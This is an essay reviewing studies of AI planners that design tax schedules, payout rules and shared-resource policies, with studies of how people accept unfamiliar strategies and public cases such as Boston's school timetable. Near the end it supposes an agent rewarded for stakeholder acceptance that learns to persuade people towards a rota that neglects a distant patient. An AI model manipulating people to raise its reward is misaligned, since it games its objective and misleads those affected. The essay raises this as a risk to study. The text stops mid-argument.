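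Both levels learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. Any change in the taxes affects what is worthwhile for the workers, and any change in their behaviour affects which taxes work best. An inexperienced worker facing random high taxes may also learn little, because even good decisions earn it almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a ceiling that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

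They compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, the 2018 US federal rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how much people reduce their earnings when taxes rise. The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, which was the next best. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two rose by about 31%.

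The 16% lead is partly due to how welfare was measured. The planner was trained to maximize the product of equality and productivity, while the Saez formula it was compared with used a different measure of welfare. In a follow-up paper, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tuned the Saez formula to maximize the same product. The planner still led by 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. They also tested the planner in a much simpler economy, where everyone makes a single decision and the Saez formula is known to be optimal, and it set almost the same taxes as the formula.

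The planner's advantage in the larger economy seems to come largely from interactions that the Saez formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sell these materials earn less, even though they do not pay the higher rate.

### An unusual tax schedule and the workers' response

Unlike most tax schedules, the planner's neither rose nor fell steadily with income. In the 2021 version with four workers, it set the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets just below and just above that range. One coin stands for $1,000, so a worker earning $100,000 would pay a higher rate on the next dollar than one earning $300,000.

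Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules. The schedules also changed with the map and the workers' starting positions, which they regard as evidence that the method adapts well. A taxpayer on $100,000 would probably still want to know why the rate is higher, and may not be satisfied to hear that it maximised the formula in a simulation.

The simulated workers found a way to reduce their taxes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 coins in tax, while one who earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays 60. The most skilled workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes under both the planner's taxes and the Saez formula, but not under the US federal rates, which rise with income and so remove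 the incentive. The planner still achieved the highest welfare, because it had trained with workers who were learning to do this.

### Tests with paid participants

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the planner's schedules on people recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One batch of 58 people played 57 games, and another of 57 people played 68. The researchers discarded 14 games with very low output. Groups of four played for five minutes at a time under no taxes, the federal rates, the Saez formula and the AI's schedule, in random order. Their pay depended on their coins after tax, minus a charge for each house they built.

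In the first batch, the AI's schedule scored about the same as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and it beat only the no-tax option by a statistically significant margin. In the second batch, the researchers used a different welfare formula, which gives more weight to poorer players, and the AI's schedule beat all three alternatives.

The 16% lead over the Saez formula had therefore disappeared, but differences between people and simulated workers may not be the only reason. The researchers removed trading from the human version because they could not find an interface that people could use easily. In the simulation, trade was one way the AI's taxes had helped poorer workers. People also behaved in ways that the simulated workers did not, such as blocking one another's access to wood and stone.

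The researchers did not ask participants whether they approved of the tax schedule. The exit survey covered what had confused them, what their strategy was and whether the software had been slow. By then participants had usually played under all four tax systems, so the researchers could easily have added a vote. The results show that people's behaviour under the AI's taxes produced outcomes that score well on the chosen formulas, but not whether the people who paid those taxes would have kept them. The 2021 follow-up used only simulated workers and describes its results as not ready for use in real policy.

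### An AI that learns to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to find a rule that players would vote for, rather than writing a formula for welfare.

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round they receive some coins, keep as many as they like and put the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player, the "head", receives 10 coins every round. The other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard ones:

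- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share of the fund.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back their own contribution plus 60%.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** each player's share depends on the fraction of their coins that they contributed.

Suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Payout to the head | Payout to each other player |
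|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under strict equality, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so players earn more by letting others contribute, and contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule solves this problem but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule helps the poorer players, but in this example the head gets back only half of what they put in. In trials of this rule with real players, the poorer ones soon learned to contribute more, while the head's contributions stayed flat.

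Training an AI directly on people would have been too slow and expensive. Koster and colleagues instead used data from earlier games to train neural networks that imitated how people contribute. They also needed a formula for how people vote:

P(player votes for rule A over rule B) = σ( 1.4 × (a − b) )

Here a is the player's total payout under rule A divided by the number of coins they receive each round, and b is the same figure for rule B. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers used this relative payout because it had predicted people's votes best in pilot games.

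The division gives poorer players considerable influence over the rule. One extra coin over the whole game raises the chance of winning an undecided player's vote from 50% to about 67% if that player has 2 coins a round, but only to about 53% if they have 10.

The AI then learned by reinforcement learning to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in a simulated tournament. Finally, new participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the standard rules, in varying order, then voted on which rule to use in a bonus game. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being used, so players had no reason to vote tactically.

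The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore favoured poorer players while penalising those who relied on others to contribute.

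Koster and colleagues also asked whether people could design an equally popular rule. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour as referees who divided the fund, and paid each one £2 per vote won. New players preferred the AI's rule, by 63.3% to 36.7%. The referees had given poorer players too little reward for contributing most of what they had. The referees had far less practice than the AI, but the result is still evidence that people may prefer a strategy they would not have devised themselves.

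### Where the lead vanished

The AI's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equal the players were at the start. The table uses vote counts from the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

| Coins per round (head, others) | Vote share of the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 64.5% |
| 10, 8 | 51.1% |
| 10, 6 | 58.2% |
| 10, 4 | 51.8% |
| 10, 2 | 43.5% |

The published paper combines the two most unequal conditions, in which the AI's rule received 47.4% of the vote, and reports no reliable difference between the rules. However, its test could detect only a lead for the AI's rule, not a loss. In the most unequal condition alone, the AI's rule lost by 13 percentage points. Chance may explain some of that gap, because four people who have just played together do not vote independently.

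The simulation had wrongly predicted that the AI's rule would win this condition, with 51.3% of the vote. A planner trained on simulated votes can only be as good as the simulation, so only a vote by real players could reveal the mistake.

### Replacing imitated people with rational ones

Imitating people requires data from thousands of participants. If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, a designer could avoid that expense by simulating players who do the same. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second AI with simulated "rational" players, who adjusted their contributions after each round in whichever direction would have earned them more.

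When players started with unequal amounts, the second AI gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and neglected the head. In a real group, the head soon stopped contributing, so the fund lost its largest potential contributor and even the poorer players suffered. Of 736 new participants who tried both rules, 421 (57.2%) preferred the one trained on imitations of people. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

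Both AIs aimed to win votes, and the rational and imitated players voted according to the same formula, which the researchers had derived from human data. The two versions differed only in how the simulated players decided what to contribute. The experiment therefore shows that a planner needs an accurate model of how people will respond, but it does not show that votes are a better goal than a welfare formula.

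To test that, researchers would have to train two planners with the same simulated people, one to maximise votes and the other to maximise equality times productivity, and let real players choose between the results. Neither programme ran this comparison, but the 57.2% figure suggests that the tax planner might have done better if its simulated workers had imitated people, who block rivals and make mistakes.

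### A welfare sum for a shared resource

In a later DeepMind study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) combined a written goal with imitations of real people. They trained a planner to maximise the total number of coins that players kept, which is a simple welfare sum.

| Planner | What it maximised | Simulated people | How real participants judged it |
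|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Equality × productivity | Self-interested learners | They were not asked |
| Democratic AI | Votes | Imitations of people | Vote |
| Rational version of Democratic AI | Votes | Self-interested learners | Vote |
| Common-pool planner | Total coins kept | Imitations of people | Questionnaire |

In this game, a planner distributes resources from a common pool to four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, up to a maximum pool of 200 units. If everyone returns about 71% of what they receive, the pool stays the same size, because 0.71 × 1.4 is about 1. If they return less, the pool shrinks, and once it is empty nobody receives anything more.

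Simple rules did badly with real players. Equal shares gave people little reason to return anything, and the pool usually collapsed. Shares in proportion to each player's last return kept more games going, but anyone who returned nothing received nothing and so could never rejoin. None of these games reached the 40th and final round with all four players still taking part.

The trained planner produced about 150% more for the players than the proportional rule, the best of the simple ones. It also reduced inequality, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4, although equality was not part of its reward. When players returned nothing, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. A plain welfare sum led to a fairly equal result in this game because excluded players could not help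 to refill the pool. In the nurse example, the same kind of formula favoured neglecting the distant patient, whose care did nothing to help the others.

The researchers used what they had learned from the planner to write a much simpler rule. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with the weight on equal shares given by

w = (pool / 200)²²

With a full pool of 200, w is 1 and everyone receives the same amount. It falls to about 0.32 at 190, about 0.10 at 180, and almost zero at 150. The rule therefore rewards contributors until the pool has nearly recovered, then gives non-contributors a share again.

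The 2024 preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* reports an experiment comparing this simple rule with the planner, with 40 groups playing under each. Players earned similar amounts under both, but the simple rule produced less inequality. The researchers then retrained the planner on more human data and used 80 groups for each. This time players earned somewhat more under the planner, but the simple rule again produced less inequality. Players also rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

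The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that people accepted slightly lower earnings in exchange for a rule they could understand. Players under the simple rule had read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the trained planner had read only that it aimed to make as much money as possible for everyone. Players may have preferred the simple rule because it was simple, because someone had explained it to them, or because it was more equal. Each group also rated only the rule it had played under, so no one compared the two directly.

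People's ratings of how understandable a rule is may also depend on whether they like it. In the earlier voting study, players described the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than strict equality, although few rules are easier to predict than equal shares.

When new groups played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule. The researchers did not report whether approval also rose. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the method to large networks of overlapping pools and again replaced the trained planner with simpler rules, but used only simulated players.

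### What a vote after play measures

Voters in the Democratic AI experiments had earned money under both rules before they chose, so they could judge the rules from experience rather than from a description. Their choice also affected what they would earn next.

Players voted mainly in their own interest. After the vote, Koster and colleagues asked them which rule was fairer, which was better for everyone and which was better for them personally. Their answers about personal benefit were by far the best predictor of their votes. A vote share of 54.5% therefore does not mean that 54.5% of players considered the rule fair. Players also knew whether they were rich or poor, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A vote taken before the researchers assigned the coins would have come closer to measuring which rule players considered fair.

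A planner that maximises the number of votes can ignore a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in their game because the poor outnumber the rich. In every unequal condition, the minority was one rich player, who had only one vote in four but could withhold up to 10 coins a round. When the rational version neglected that player, the fund was smaller for everyone.

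A poor minority would have no such power. If three players received 10 coins a round and the fourth received 2, the fourth could withhold only 2 of the 32 coins, so a planner that paid this player nothing would risk one vote and at most a sixteenth of the fund. The planner might still pay the poor player, because the voting formula makes a poor person's vote possible to win with a small payment, but nothing in its goal would require it to. Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could add constraints to protect particular groups. Such a constraint would be another written moral rule, and someone would have to decide which groups it covers.

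Even a unanimous vote would leave out people who are not in the game. The participants were online workers in Britain and the United States, and their choices affected only the four people in each group. A real tax system also affects children and future residents, who cannot vote on it. If Gabriel is right that legitimacy depends on principles that everyone affected can regard as fair, a vote among the current players is not enough to establish it. For example, the members of a fishing cooperative might all vote for a rule that lets them catch as much as possible before they retire, leaving few fish for the next generation.

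## Studies of how people receive strategies they would not have chosen

Players in the Democratic AI experiments voted on rules they had just played under, and the winning rule could affect their pay. Most studies of how people react to unfamiliar strategies require less of their participants, and "acceptance" can mean at least four things. In the nurse example, stated approval might be a resident saying in a survey that the two-hour rota is fair. Compliance might be the nurse following it. Trust might be the manager expecting the scheduler's next rota to be good as well. Willingness to live with the result might be the distant patient choosing, after a month of short visits, to keep the rota when free to change it. One kind of acceptance is weak evidence of another, since a nurse who thinks the rota is wrong may still follow it to keep the job.

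### A tip that seemed wrong

These reactions are easiest to study in tasks where everyone agrees on the aim. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) had people manage a virtual kitchen. Players assigned workers to chop, cook and plate four burgers, and earned a larger bonus for finishing in fewer time steps. The chef was quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server was the opposite, and the sous-chef was average at everything. Players could discover these speeds only by trying the workers out.

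In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds and players had four more rounds with the other two workers. The fastest possible time was then 34 steps, but reaching it required the server to cook two of the burgers, which players had just learned never to allow.

The researchers first recorded 172 people playing this version without advice. They then used reinforcement learning to estimate how good each possible move was, and searched for the simple rule that would have helped those players most:

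gain from a tip = average over recorded games of Σ [ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is a situation a player faced, a is the move the player made, and a′ is the move the player would have made by following the tip. Q is the highest total reward still achievable after a given move. A tip scores high if it corrects mistakes that lose a lot of reward, even if those mistakes are rare.

Another 1,011 people then played with one of three tips or with none.

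| Tip after the chef left | Where it came from | Players who reached 34 steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | The formula above | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | The favourite of earlier players | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | A cruder formula that copied the optimal policy's most frequent moves | Under 1% |
| None | – | Under 1% |

Players told to have the server cook twice finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, significantly faster than any other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to get as fast as this group was in its first round after the chef left.

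Even so, the best tip drew more negative comments than the one from earlier players, and fewer people followed it. The researchers had not told anyone where the tips came from, so players were objecting to the advice itself, not to getting it from a computer. Several said they had ignored it at first and found it useful later. One said it had seemed counter-intuitive because the server was slow, and that they had tried it only after running into trouble. Compliance more than doubled over the four rounds, but one player tried the tip in two rounds, did badly both times and gave up on it.

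Compliance was higher with the earlier players' tip, but most people who complied would probably have done the same without it. People who saw no tip were about as likely to have the server cook once as people who were told to. An agent rewarded for compliance alone could score well by recommending whatever people already do.

Correct advice can also make people perform worse. Having the sous-chef plate twice is part of the optimal strategy, but players who saw this tip did worse than players who saw no tip. The tip concerned the end of the game, when little time could be saved, and drew players' attention away from cooking, which was the bottleneck. Players told to have the server cook twice were more likely to work out other parts of the optimal strategy on their own, such as having the server chop once.

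When the chef stayed, the best strategy was less surprising and the tips mattered less. Among 1,317 players of that version, 35% of those told "Chef should never plate" reached the fastest possible time by the last round, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

### Partners in a card game

Players in the kitchen game could ignore a tip, but people who work with an agent have to cope with whatever it does. Researchers have studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build stacks of cards in order and share a score of up to 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of the partner's red cards.

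In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play Hanabi with two AI partners, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that followed hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, teams scored no better with the learned partner, and people found it unpredictable and untrustworthy. They disliked playing with it even when the team did well.

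Learned partners fared better four years later. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) compared five learned agents with three rule-based ones, including one that moved at random. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated them on teamwork. Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. People rated Other-Play, a learned agent that had received poor ratings in 2021, about the same as SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent. People therefore do not always prefer rule-based partners, and how an agent was trained seems to matter.

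The explanation may lie in how the agents use hints. Agents that train with copies of themselves can develop private codes. Two copies might learn that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", which would baffle a human partner. Other-Play's training discourages codes that depend on arbitrary choices, such as which colour stands for what. Off-belief learning goes further by training the agent, at its first level, to rely only on the facts of the game and read no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. At each later level, the agent assumes that its partner plays like the level below. A person can follow this kind of play without learning a code.

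The off-belief agents may also have made fewer moves that looked foolish. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was already known not to fit. Other-Play made this mistake in about 1.2% of its moves when paired with other programs, compared with 0.8–1.0% for the off-belief agents. However, how often an agent made this mistake did not significantly predict its teamwork ratings once the random agent was excluded.

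Discarding a card known to be useful did predict lower ratings, but only weakly. Siu and colleagues calculate that making this mistake one percentage point more often is associated with a 9-point drop on their 35-point scale. That figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made the mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

The team's score predicted the ratings poorly. Without the random agent, the correlation between the two was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Other-Play had the best average score when paired with a wide range of agents, yet people gave it a low rating. The experiment cannot identify which feature of the off-belief agents people liked, because these agents differed from the others in several ways. For example, they used a more varied mix of moves than any agent except the random one.

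Removing every move that looks foolish would also remove some that help the team. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, trained a Hanabi agent called Cyclone to play with a model of Kantack's own decisions. Human players often avoid discarding a 5, because doing so lowers the highest score the team can still reach. Cyclone learned to discard a 5 when the team was unlikely to play it before the game ended, which raised the team's expected score. In a contest with 21 people it had never played with, Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent. The contest did not establish which partner people preferred. For moves that only look like mistakes, Siu and colleagues suggest either training the agent not to make them or explaining them to people beforehand.

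### Whether people pass the strategy on

People may adopt a surprising strategy while an AI is there to demonstrate it and drop it afterwards. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people. Each player made ten moves through a network of links that added or subtracted points. Taking the best immediate reward each time earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which opened the way to links worth 400:

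3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

For the first six moves, a player who does this is behind a player who takes 200 points on every move, but after the seventh move is ahead by 1,450 points to 1,400.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were AI agents trained on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying the same networks on their own. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

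Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In the 15 populations that began with AI agents, people learned it readily. It lasted through every later generation in 9 of them and died out in the other 6. In each later generation of these populations, about 30% to 50% of people described the strategy in their own words, which shows that many understood what they were copying.

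The experiment's conditions favoured adoption of the loss-seeking strategy. The researchers removed the roughly 9% of networks in which grabbing immediate rewards worked better. In pilot experiments, people had found simpler strategies without help and had been unable to learn more complicated ones. Players could see who had scored best, and 87% chose to learn from that person or machine. In computer simulations, the strategy did not last when it was hard to teach or when scores were too noisy to tell who was doing well.

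The dependence on visible scores matters for moral strategies because a strategy could spread without being accepted by the people it affects. If a health service ranked its clinics by total units of health, managers might copy the top clinic's "near only" rota even if no distant patient accepted it. The ranking gives residents who reject total health as the measure no reason to change their minds. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may leave some strategies unexplored for good ethical or social reasons.

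### Advice about right and wrong

When the disagreement is moral, people may approve of a strategy in general and still not want it applied to themselves. In surveys published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. People tended to approve of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. However, the respondents were imagining the choice and had no experience with such cars.

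Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied trust in moral advisers in four experiments with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas about killing one person to save several. An adviser, described as either a human expert or an AI, recommended the killing because it would have better consequences or rejected it because killing is wrong.

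Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice (a standardised effect of 0.12), and were less willing to rely on them in future (0.25). Both effects are below 0.3, the size the researchers had planned the experiment around and considered small to medium.

Participants' trust in utilitarian advisers depended on the dilemma. When the death was a side effect, as when poisonous gas is redirected from a crowded room to one with a single occupant, 70% of participants favoured saving the larger group, and they trusted utilitarian advisers more. When the killing was the means of saving the others, 42% were for it and 46% against, and they trusted utilitarian advisers less. Most of this difference in trust reflects whether participants agreed with the advice. After the researchers adjusted for participants' own opinions, participants slightly preferred non-utilitarian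 advisers in both kinds of dilemma.

The second experiment, with 1,030 people, included dilemmas that were closer to a comparison of total welfare. In one, a man can give his savings to an effective malaria charity or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Across the two dilemmas of this type, 67% of participants preferred to help the person closer to home and 22% chose the greater total benefit. Over the whole experiment, participants trusted non-utilitarian advisers more than utilitarian ones (an effect of 0.42) and human advisers more than AI ones (an effect of 0.29).

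When Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, the distrust of utilitarian advisers disappeared in the dilemmas about whom to help but remained in the dilemmas about killing. Participants expected an AI to be utilitarian, which may explain why the remaining distrust was weaker for AI advisers than for human ones. An agent that maximises welfare by helping strangers therefore seems to lose trust mainly because people disagree with its advice. Its designers could regain that trust by changing the advice or by persuading people to agree with it.

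Moral advice can influence people even when they consider its source less reliable. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. GPT-4o had written a selfish and a generous argument for each dilemma, and the researchers attributed them either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to their answers. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice.

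A second experiment, with 490 people, first let participants see how good the adviser was. One version answered their questions sensibly, while the other gave absurd answers, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the absurd adviser at −33 and the sensible one at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. When both versions then gave the same advice about a moral dilemma, the researchers found no difference in how far it moved people's answers. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though obviously bad reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

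If people follow moral advice even when they rate its source poorly and are given no reason for it, their compliance is weak evidence that they have considered and accepted the advice.

### When contact with the system changes the judgement

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM's influence on people's moral views lasts in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason as a utilitarian, and had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of the two.

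The researchers measured each person's leaning towards rules and towards good consequences separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a better result overall, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm and both principles forbid the act. Let p be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when both principles forbid them, and q the share that the person rejects when the principles conflict. The standard formulas are

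U = p − q and D = q / (1 − U)

U measures a person's utilitarian leaning, and D measures their rule-based leaning. Someone who rejects 90% of the acts that both principles forbid and 50% of the others has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. Because U and D are separate scores, a person can give more weight to consequences without becoming less averse to causing harm.

The two groups had similar leanings a week before the conversations. The table shows how far apart they were afterwards, in standard deviations.

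| Leaning | Straight after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (higher in the group that talked with the rule-based model) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian (higher in the group that talked with the utilitarian model) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The gap in rule-based leaning shrank by about two-fifths over those two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decline as slight. Participants also answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they gave after the conversation. Still, the gaps that remained after two weeks were substantial.

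A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that did not talk with a model. Participants also gave their views on 11 new policies that the models had not been told to discuss. Talking with the rule-based model strengthened people's rule-based leaning, and this change was associated with less support for policies as different as abortion freedom and restrictions on gun ownership. The researchers suggest that people who care more about breaking moral rules are more reluctant to endorse any contested change. They found no such indirect effect on policy views for the utilitarian model. The link between leanings and policy views is less certain than the shift in leanings, because the researchers randomly assigned the model but not the leaning, so something else about the conversations could have affected both.

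A survey taken before a system is deployed may therefore produce different results from one taken a year later. Suppose acceptance of "near only" rose from 20% to 70% after residents began using a chatbot to ask about their nurse's visits. The acceptance figures alone would not show whether residents had seen unexpected benefits, as the kitchen players did, whether the distant patients had stopped hoping for anything better, or whether the chatbot had persuaded people to accept the strategy.

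The difference matters most if the agent is rewarded for acceptance. Suppose designers add 0.1 points to the welfare sum for every percentage point of acceptance, and the agent can talk with stakeholders. In the final two columns of this invented example, the agent persuades as many people as it can.

| Rota | Units of health | Acceptance at first | Score at first | Acceptance after persuasion | Score after persuasion |
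|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near only | 36 | 20% | 38 | 70% | 43 |
| Two hours to the distant patient | 32 | 80% | 40 | 100% | 42 |
| Equal shares | 28 | 90% | 37 | 100% | 38 |

At first the agent does best with the two-hour rota, as its designers presumably hoped. Once it can change people's minds, it does best by arguing for "near only", and the distant patient is again left without care. No one in these experiments trained an agent to do this. Lyu and colleagues told their models which principle to argue from, whereas an agent rewarded for acceptance would have a reason to find persuasive arguments on its own.

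Designers could base the acceptance score only on people who had never talked with the agent. But if those people had also never lived under the rota, they would lack the kind of experience that gave many kitchen players good reason to change their minds.

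## Public cases in which an optimised plan or an approval-trained system was rejected

Most participants in the studies of advice and card games had little at stake. Occasionally an optimised plan affects people's children or medical care, and they publicly reject it. These cases show why people with more at stake object, but not how often they do, because newspapers cover protests and seldom cover plans that people tolerate. Two of the best-documented cases, Boston's school timetable and Oregon's list of medical treatments, involved no learning agent. Planners calculated the best result under a written goal, so these cases provide evidence about whether people accept such a result, but not about whether training would find it.

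### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools in turn. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but the district would have needed far more buses if every school had started then.

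MIT researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin had won a city competition with a program that planned bus routes, and they extended it to choose school start times. According to *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018), the program optimised for more sleep for high school students, getting young children home before dark, support for children with special needs, lower costs and greater equity. The Boston School Committee approved the plan, which gave 84% of schools a new start time, on 6 December 2017.

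The table combines the district's forecasts with the figures by race that WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reported.

| | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8:00 | 27% | Over 94% |
| Elementary students leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
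| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |

The plan did very well on the two goals in the top rows. It also removed the racial gap in early starts, but only by giving every group more of them. Like the equality measure for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a formula that only compares groups with one another does not account for that kind of harm.

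Few objectors opposed the main goal. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the local branch of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and two other groups welcomed later high school starts. But they said no research supported a 7:15 start for the youngest children, and they rejected the district's measure of equity.

The two sides counted different students. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started school between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white students before. That figure covers all ages, but the civil rights groups looked only at elementary schools, where more than two-thirds of Black and Latino students would have started outside those hours. They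 also argued that the same timetable would be harder on some families than others, because parents in low-wage jobs have less freedom to rearrange their shifts and less money for childcare when school ends at 1:15 or 1:55. After-school care for two children at one Boston YMCA already cost over $700 a month.

A parent could accept every goal, including the district's version of equity, and still object to the disruption. Some children's start time moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and 17 elementary schools faced a shift of two hours or more. Families with children at different schools might have had to manage three bus schedules. Ito's list of goals does not include staying close to the existing times, so this is a practical example of a value missing from the rule. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which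 amounts to a hard constraint. Goodman thinks the program could have produced a more stable timetable with some loss of equity, but does not estimate how large that loss would be.

Other complaints concerned the process. In *BPS Parent*, a father's column in a local newspaper, Karp cited the saying "You can't get to a good place in a bad way." The district reached about 10,000 people through a consultation that included 17 community meetings, but according to Goodman it did not adequately explain how the plan would change students' schedules. Families learned their new times only nine months before they were due to take effect, and had no tool for exploring alternatives or procedure for challenging the result.

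More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December. The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* printed his letter in full. Chang defended the goals but wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

It is less clear whether the protesters spoke for Boston's families. Ito had co-signed a newspaper article criticising how the city handled the plan, and he celebrated when the district dropped it. The MIT researchers later showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Some protesters may have been defending an advantage, like the invented residents who wanted the nurse to visit their street before a poorer one. But the civil rights groups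 objected on behalf of poorer families, so that explanation doesn't fit them.

Ito now believes that people would have judged the new timetable better overall if they had understood its purpose. Goodman is less confident, and suggests that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it. Even families who understood the reason for a 7:15 start would still have had to get their six-year-olds to school by then.

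### Oregon's first list of treatments

In 1989 Oregon began planning to offer basic health care to all its residents. Many had no private insurance and did not qualify for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The state would rank medical treatments and pay for them in order, starting from the top, until its budget ran out.

A commission of doctors, members of the public and others began with a formula. Hadorn, in *Oregon priority-setting process*, describes the standard theory, which ranks treatments by

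cost of the treatment / expected health benefit

Treatments with low ratios go near the top of the list. If the figures are right, working down the list produces the greatest total health benefit for a given budget. The list is therefore the optimal strategy for a welfare sum that counts only health, like the sum that favoured "near only".

Oregonians first heard on 2 May 1990 about a ranking of roughly 2,000 medical procedures that later became known as "the first list, quickly dumped" (Perry and Hotze, 2011). Many of its rankings looked absurd. In the best-known example, capping a tooth ranked above surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal without treatment.

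Invented figures show how the formula can produce such a ranking even when nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

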